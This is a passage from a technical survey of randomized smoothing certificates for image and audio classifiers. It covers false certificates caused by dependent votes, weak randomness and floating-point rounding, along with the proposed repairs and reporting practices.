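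The table compares LipNeXt with smoothing. The smoothing figures are Delattre and colleagues' measurements of the unmodified Carlini system, which avoid the problem with input-dependent scoring. The two lines of research usually report results at different radii. Where the radii in the table differ, the smoothing figure is for the larger one, so smoothing would do at least as well at LipNeXt's radius.

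| Dataset | LipNeXt | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.2% at 0.14 | 69.6% at 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 22.4% at 1.00 | 51.6% at 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.7% at 0.14 | 77.5% at 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.8% at 0.42 | 58.3% at 0.50 |

Smoothing is far ahead on ImageNet, but the methods are close on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt has the higher ordinary accuracy (92.7% against 86.7%). The comparison also reflects differences in training data, since the smoothing system uses classifiers pretrained on large image collections, while LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet alone for the ImageNet results and on CIFAR-10 plus generated images for the CIFAR-10 results. Extra data can't explain the whole ImageNet gap, because Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 with a much smaller network trained only on ImageNet.

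LipNeXt has improved with size, but slowly. Doubling its parameters from one to two billion raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.1% to 22.4%. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised this accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve it.

LipNeXt's main practical advantages are that it is faster, needing one run per image where smoothing needed 10,000 in the ImageNet comparison, and that it has no sampling error. Hu and colleagues argue that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate would take many more samples. They overstate the second point, because with 100,000 samples a much stricter α barely reduces the radius.

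Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on ImageNet. That is no longer true, since LipNeXt trains on ImageNet with two billion parameters, more than twice as many as Carlini and colleagues' denoiser and classifier combined. Smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet images than LipNeXt at radius 1.0, and it can do so with a classifier that someone else has already trained.

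## Checking that a certificate is valid and what it says

The 2019 theorem holds for any function f, but it assumes independent votes, exact Gaussian noise and sums without rounding error. A computer program only approximates these conditions, and with some models a tiny departure from them can produce a false certificate. A valid certificate covers whether the label can change, not whether the label is correct, so it can guarantee less than a user expects.

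### Independent answers

The phrase "any function" includes functions with random outputs. But Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that f's outputs must not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. Their counterexample is a model that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 for every call after that.

At the usual settings, CERTIFY makes 100,100 calls per image. The first nine images therefore get label 0 by a unanimous vote, with the largest radius the procedure can return (1.91 at σ = 0.5). From the eleventh image on, every image gets label 1 with the same radius. Someone who submits the same photograph in both groups receives two contradictory certificates.

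The error arises because the Clopper–Pearson bound treats the 100,000 votes as independent draws with the same probability. Here, the number of calls the model has already answered determines nearly all of the votes.

Voráček and Hein don't name any deployed system that breaks the condition, but some ordinary engineering plausibly could. Many networks contain batch normalization, which rescales features by their average. If a developer leaves it in training mode, the average comes from the other images in the same batch, so each copy's label depends on them. A service might also cache its answers and reuse them for nearly identical inputs, in which case every noisy copy could get the first copy's label. The service's owner might replace the model partway through the sampling, or change how it responds after noticing thousands of similar queries.

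Dependence between votes could make a certified radius much too large. Suppose a service processes 1,000 copies at a time and always gives a whole batch the same label, which is A for 95% of batches. The 100,000 votes then amount to 100 independent ones. All 100 batches return A about 0.6% of the time, six times the usual α of 0.1%. CERTIFY then returns a radius of 1.91 at σ = 0.5, although a 95% vote supports only 0.82.

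A user can check for such effects by resubmitting the same noisy copies in a different order and in different batch sizes. If the model is meant to be deterministic, a changed label is a warning. Unchanged labels are weaker evidence that there are none, since the million-call model would pass this test most of the time.

The noise must also be random. Computers usually generate random numbers with a fixed formula, and an attacker who can alter the formula can alter the certificate. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, changed one bit in every 64 inside a widely used generator. The change caused robustness to be misstated by a factor of up to 81, yet the altered generator still passed the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency. Voráček and Hein suggest using a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient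 statistical test should be able to distinguish from true randomness.

### A one-line classifier with a false certificate

Rounding can also produce a false certificate, even when f has no memory and the random numbers are good. Voráček and Hein demonstrate this with a classifier that takes a single number x and returns 1 if

(x − a) + a = x,

and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds, so f returns 1 everywhere and every radius is correct.

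With a set to 210/255, or about 0.82, and σ to 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of the input a passed the test on a computer. A simple confidence bound then gave a certified radius of 1.26, and the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound would give 1.9. The input 0 is 0.82 away from a, within both radii, but only 46% of its noisy copies passed, so g returns 0 there.

This happens because computers store numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so they represent small numbers more finely than large ones. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can store 0.812 and 0.813 but nothing between them, whereas near 0.012 it can store 0.0120, 0.0121 and 0.0122.

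Suppose a is 0.824 on this computer. A noisy copy of a lands near 0.012 only if the noise is near −0.812. The computer stores that noise to three significant digits, so the copy can be 0.011, 0.012 or 0.013, but never 0.0123. A noisy copy of 0 can be 0.0123, because the noise is then 0.0123, which the computer can store in three significant digits.

The classifier f detects this difference by subtracting a from x and then adding it back. When x is 0.0123, x − a is −0.8117, which the computer rounds to −0.812. Adding a back gives 0.012, which doesn't equal x, so f returns 0. When x is 0.012, the subtraction needs no rounding, and f returns 1. In effect, f checks whether x could have come from adding noise to a. Real computers keep about 7 or 16 digits instead of three, but f can still detect a discrepancy in the last digit.

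Rounding after the noise is added is harmless because it counts as part of f. In this example, the computer rounds the noise before adding it to the input, which the theorem doesn't cover. The proof relies on the sets of noisy copies around two nearby inputs sharing most of their points, but on a computer the two sets can consist partly of different numbers.

For a single number, the noisy values possible from the original and from the altered input still overlap a good deal, but for images the overlap can almost vanish. Voráček and Hein consider changing a CIFAR-10 image by at most two grey levels per value. For at least half of the 3,072 values, they can choose the change so that a noisy value from the original has at most a 99% chance of also being possible for the altered image. The chance that a whole noisy copy of the original is also possible for the altered image is then at most 0.99^1536,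 or about 2 in 10 million. For 100,000 copies, the chance that this is true of any of them is at most about 2%. Without some assumption about f, the votes around one image therefore give almost no information about the votes around the other.

### A false certificate for every test image

The same trick works on real photographs. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that applies the one-line test to every value of a stored image and returns 1 only if all the values pass. At σ = 1, the standard procedure certifies the stored image with a radius of 3.81. When they raised 512 randomly chosen values by one grey level, a change of length 0.09, the share of noisy copies that passed fell to 20% or less for every image in the CIFAR-10 test set.

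To build a complete classifier, they divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five and stored 1,000 test images with their correct groups. When a noisy copy passes the rounding test for a stored image, the classifier returns that image's group. Otherwise, it chooses the group by checking whether one particular colour value is above half brightness.

The standard procedure gives this classifier 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on the 1,000 images, yet each image has an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.97. The attacker moves the deciding value by 240 grey levels and lowers every other value by one level, so that the image no longer matches the stored copy.

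A network made only of linear layers and ReLU activations can perform the matching, so an ordinary architecture does not rule it out. Voráček and Hein describe how a company might exploit this if a regulator certified products on a known or leaked test set. The company would use the false classifier for inputs near the stored images and an ordinary network for everything else. They compare this to the carmakers that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the tests ran.

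An auditor who could only send queries would see good accuracy on new images and perfect certificates on the known ones. Testing on secret images would defeat this scheme, because the company could not have stored them, but it would not fix the underlying fault.

### A repair that works for any model

One possible repair is to treat the rounding error as a tiny attack on each noisy copy and count a vote only if f provably withstands it. This would require analyzing f, so the method would then depend on the architecture. It would also be impractical for deep networks. Voráček and Hein estimate that multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound between 10^30 and 10^130 for the ResNets usually smoothed, which is too large to be useful even for errors of about 10^−8.

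Their own repair changes only how the program generates the noisy images:

1. Calculate, to very high precision, the probability that exact Gaussian noise would round to each whole number of grey levels.
2. Divide the possible values of a 64-bit random integer into intervals whose sizes match those probabilities.
3. For each pixel value, draw a random integer and look up its interval, which gives the noise in whole grey levels.
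4. Add the noise to the pixel value, limit the result to a fixed wide range, and pass the image to f.

The pixel and the noise are both whole numbers, so the computer adds them exactly. The result has the same distribution as adding exact Gaussian noise to the pixel and then rounding. The rounding therefore comes after the noise, as the theorem requires, and the certificate covers f together with this rounding step. The 64-bit limit leaves a small error, but the chance that it affects any value in 100,000 noisy ImageNet images is less than 1 in 200,000. For the one-line classifier, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is consistent with the label changing at 0.82.

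The repair adds almost no computing time if the program generates one set of noise and reuses it for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and an ImageNet image with 10,000 copies took 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65. With fresh noise for each image, the times rose to 31.7 and 129 seconds. Reusing noise doesn't break the independence condition, because the votes for any one image are still independent, but an unlucky set of noise can produce false certificates for many images at once.

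The method is simplest for images, whose values are already whole-number grey levels. For other data, the user can round the input to a grid, certify the rounded input, and subtract the distance between the original and rounded inputs from the radius. With 3,072 values and grid steps of 0.001, this reduces the radius by at most 0.028 (the paper gives 0.055).

Ordinary models gave nearly the same results with and without the repair. For one noise-trained CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without it. The largest difference in any CIFAR-10 comparison was one percentage point, or five images out of 500, where the repaired procedure certified more. Older published results are therefore unlikely to be badly wrong because of rounding. But similar totals don't prove that each certificate is valid, and Voráček and Hein recommend the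 repaired version for images because it adds almost no overhead.

### Rounding in other methods, and testing by attack

Certificates that don't use sampling can fail in a similar way. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked linear classifiers, for which the radius has an exact formula. Rounding sometimes makes the computed radius slightly larger than the true one. They searched just inside the computed radius and found label changes for about half of their larger random classifiers. The rate fell to about 5% when they also allowed for rounding in the length of the perturbation. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly approved about 16% of their attacks on an ordinary network trained on MNIST.

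The proposed remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range that is sure to contain it. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius isn't reliable, because the size of the error depends on the model and the data. For some specially constructed linear classifiers, the label can change at points more than 0.1 inside the computed radius.

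Jin and colleagues also reported success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing on MNIST, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them. They suggest that the attack counted any majority for another label as a success, even when the votes were too close to show that g's label had changed. The attack also tried many perturbations for each image, so some would appear to succeed by chance. Anyone who attacks a certificate should therefore confirm a suspected change of label with fresh noisy copies and a confidence bound.

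A failed attack is much weaker evidence. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a smoothed detector with attacks designed for a different model and found the results consistent with its certificates. The paper describes this experiment as a consistency check that cannot replace the formal guarantee. Good certificates don't guarantee the best practical defence. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) found that the settings that give high certified robustness differ greatly from those that stop query-based attacks while preserving accuracy.

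### Which input the radius describes

A certified radius is a distance in the space where the program adds the noise. For images, this is usually the space of pixel values. For sound, there are several choices, including the recorded waveform and features that measure the energy in each frequency band. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a reader can confuse the resulting certificates.

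On a dataset of environmental sounds, smoothing with noise added to the features certified the correct label at a radius above zero for 68.4% of clips, compared with 65.5% when the noise was added to the waveform. The higher figure isn't evidence of better protection against altered recordings, because the conversion from waveform to features is nonlinear and a small change in one can be a large change in the other.

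Two waveform certificates with the same radius can also differ in meaning. Park and colleagues obtained a median radius of 0.008 for both one-second speech clips and five-second environmental sounds. They had adjusted all the clips to the same average loudness, so the longer ones had about √5 times the ℓ2 norm. Relative to the signal, the radius was therefore about 7 decibels smaller for the longer clips. They recommend reporting the radius relative to signal strength as well as in raw units.

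Processing the input after adding noise can also affect certification. Clipping the noisy waveform to a fixed range lowered the share of certified speech recordings from 92% to 80%. The certificate is still valid for the original recording, but it covers a classifier that clips its input, so it doesn't apply to a deployed system that doesn't clip.

### Certified wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues argue that the certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest change of label. Researchers often describe it as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the two distances are the same only if the model's original label is correct.

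For a random classifier that ignores its input and returns the same label 75% of the time, the two-class formula gives every input a radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5. These certificates are all valid, and even cautious, because no perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's label. But the classifier would be useless on most tasks.

An attacker can also produce a wrong label that has its own certificate. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) does this with image changes that are large in norm but hard for a person to notice. In one case, a smoothed ImageNet classifier mislabelled the altered image and certified it with a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. Both certificates are true, because the altered image lies outside the original's certified radius. If the original was labelled correctly, the two certified balls have different labels and cannot overlap, so the images are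 at least 0.37 apart.

A certificate doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input, as Cullen and colleagues conclude, but it is still useful when the attacker's limit is known. If an attacker can move an image by at most 0.3 and the image that arrives has a radius of 0.5, the original must lie inside the certified ball. The attack therefore did not change g's label, although that label may have been wrong already. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee for bounded attacks, but they worry that people who hear of a "guarantee" will forget its conditions and neglect other security measures.

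Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip perturbations smaller than it, and *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses certificates to find better adversarial examples. They would therefore show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. But keeping certificates secret offers little protection against someone who can query f directly, because that person can estimate the radius themselves.

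Certified accuracy partly addresses the objection about wrong labels, because it counts only images that g labels correctly. On a test with two equally common classes, the constant classifier would score at most 50%, however large its radii. Computing the score requires the true labels, which researchers have for a test set but a deployed system doesn't have for incoming images. If those images resemble the test set, certified accuracy still predicts what share of them will get the right label under attack, but not which ones.

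### Averages that a few easy inputs can raise

Papers often summarize a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for images it misclassifies. Sun and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every image "cat", which can have an arbitrarily large average. They also reviewed ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that changed the base model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based that claim on the average without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

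The average certified radius gives disproportionate weight to easy images, because the radius grows fastest when p_A is close to 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to an image's radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing, even though the image is then close to being classified correctly.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classifiers on a test set with two equally common classes. One always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the images with a unanimous vote. The other gives every image the correct label with p_A = 0.9. With σ = 1, the number of noisy copies determines which has the higher average radius:

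| Copies per image | Constant classifier | Correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead. With 100,000 copies its average is about 1.9, while the other classifier can never exceed 1.28.

To see how much this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues deliberately trained for easy images. Partway through noise training, they discarded the images that the network rarely labelled correctly under noise. They showed it the easiest remaining ones more often, and searched for noise that would still fool it on those. The table compares the result with plain noise training and with CAT-RS, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5:

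| Training method | Average radius | Accuracy at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.56 | 69% | 46% | 24% | 9% |
| CAT-RS | 0.76 | 62% | 51% | 39% | 27% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.76 | 59% | 50% | 39% | 29% |

The method that ignores hard images has the highest average by a small margin. The higher average reflects a real gain, since the method does much better than noise training at large radii. But its accuracy at radius 0 is nine points lower, which the average doesn't show. A face-recognition model trained this way might never learn some people's faces.

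Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius, using the best σ for that radius. This compares training methods fairly, but the figures may come from several classifiers, so someone deploying one system needs the certified accuracy at every radius for a single σ. Sun and colleagues also suggest publishing the distribution of p_A, measured with many noisy copies of each image. If one model has a larger share of images than another above every p_A threshold from 0.5 to 1, it should be better for any number of copies.

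### What a published certificate should state

A radius or a certified accuracy has a clear meaning only together with the conditions behind it. The last column of this table gives the details for Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet result at radius 0.5:

| Item | What to state | 2019 ImageNet result |
|---|---|---|
| Certified object | Everything that takes part in the vote, including any denoiser, and where the noise enters | Vote of a ResNet-50, with noise added to the pixels |
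| Norm | How the radius measures a change, and in what units | ℓ2, pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| σ | Kind and level of noise, and whether it varies with the input | Gaussian, 0.25 for every image |
| n | Number of copies, and whether the user fixed it in advance | 100 to choose the label and 100,000 to certify it, fixed in advance |
| α | Failure probability, and whether it holds for each input or on average | 0.001 for each image |
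| Clean accuracy | Accuracy without an attack, next to certified accuracy | 67% clean, 49% certified, on 500 images |
| Access used | Access needed to prepare the model, and to certify it | Training the weights to prepare it, labels only to certify it |
| Arithmetic | How the program generates and rounds the noise | Ordinary floating point |

The entry for n, the number of noise samples, matters because stopping sampling early requires a special method, such as Voráček's confidence sequences, and researchers should name the one they used. Access needs separate entries for certification and training because a certificate computed from the model's predicted labels alone may still depend on training that changed every weight.

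Readers can't check the arithmetic from a description alone, so they also need the code. Cullen and colleagues suggest following the example of differential privacy, where researchers found in 2012 that rounding in the noise could break the privacy guarantee. Developers later built corrected methods into OpenDP, an open library whose contributors check both the proofs and the programs. Cullen and colleagues would like a similar library for robustness certificates, which would also let researchers compare methods on the same code.
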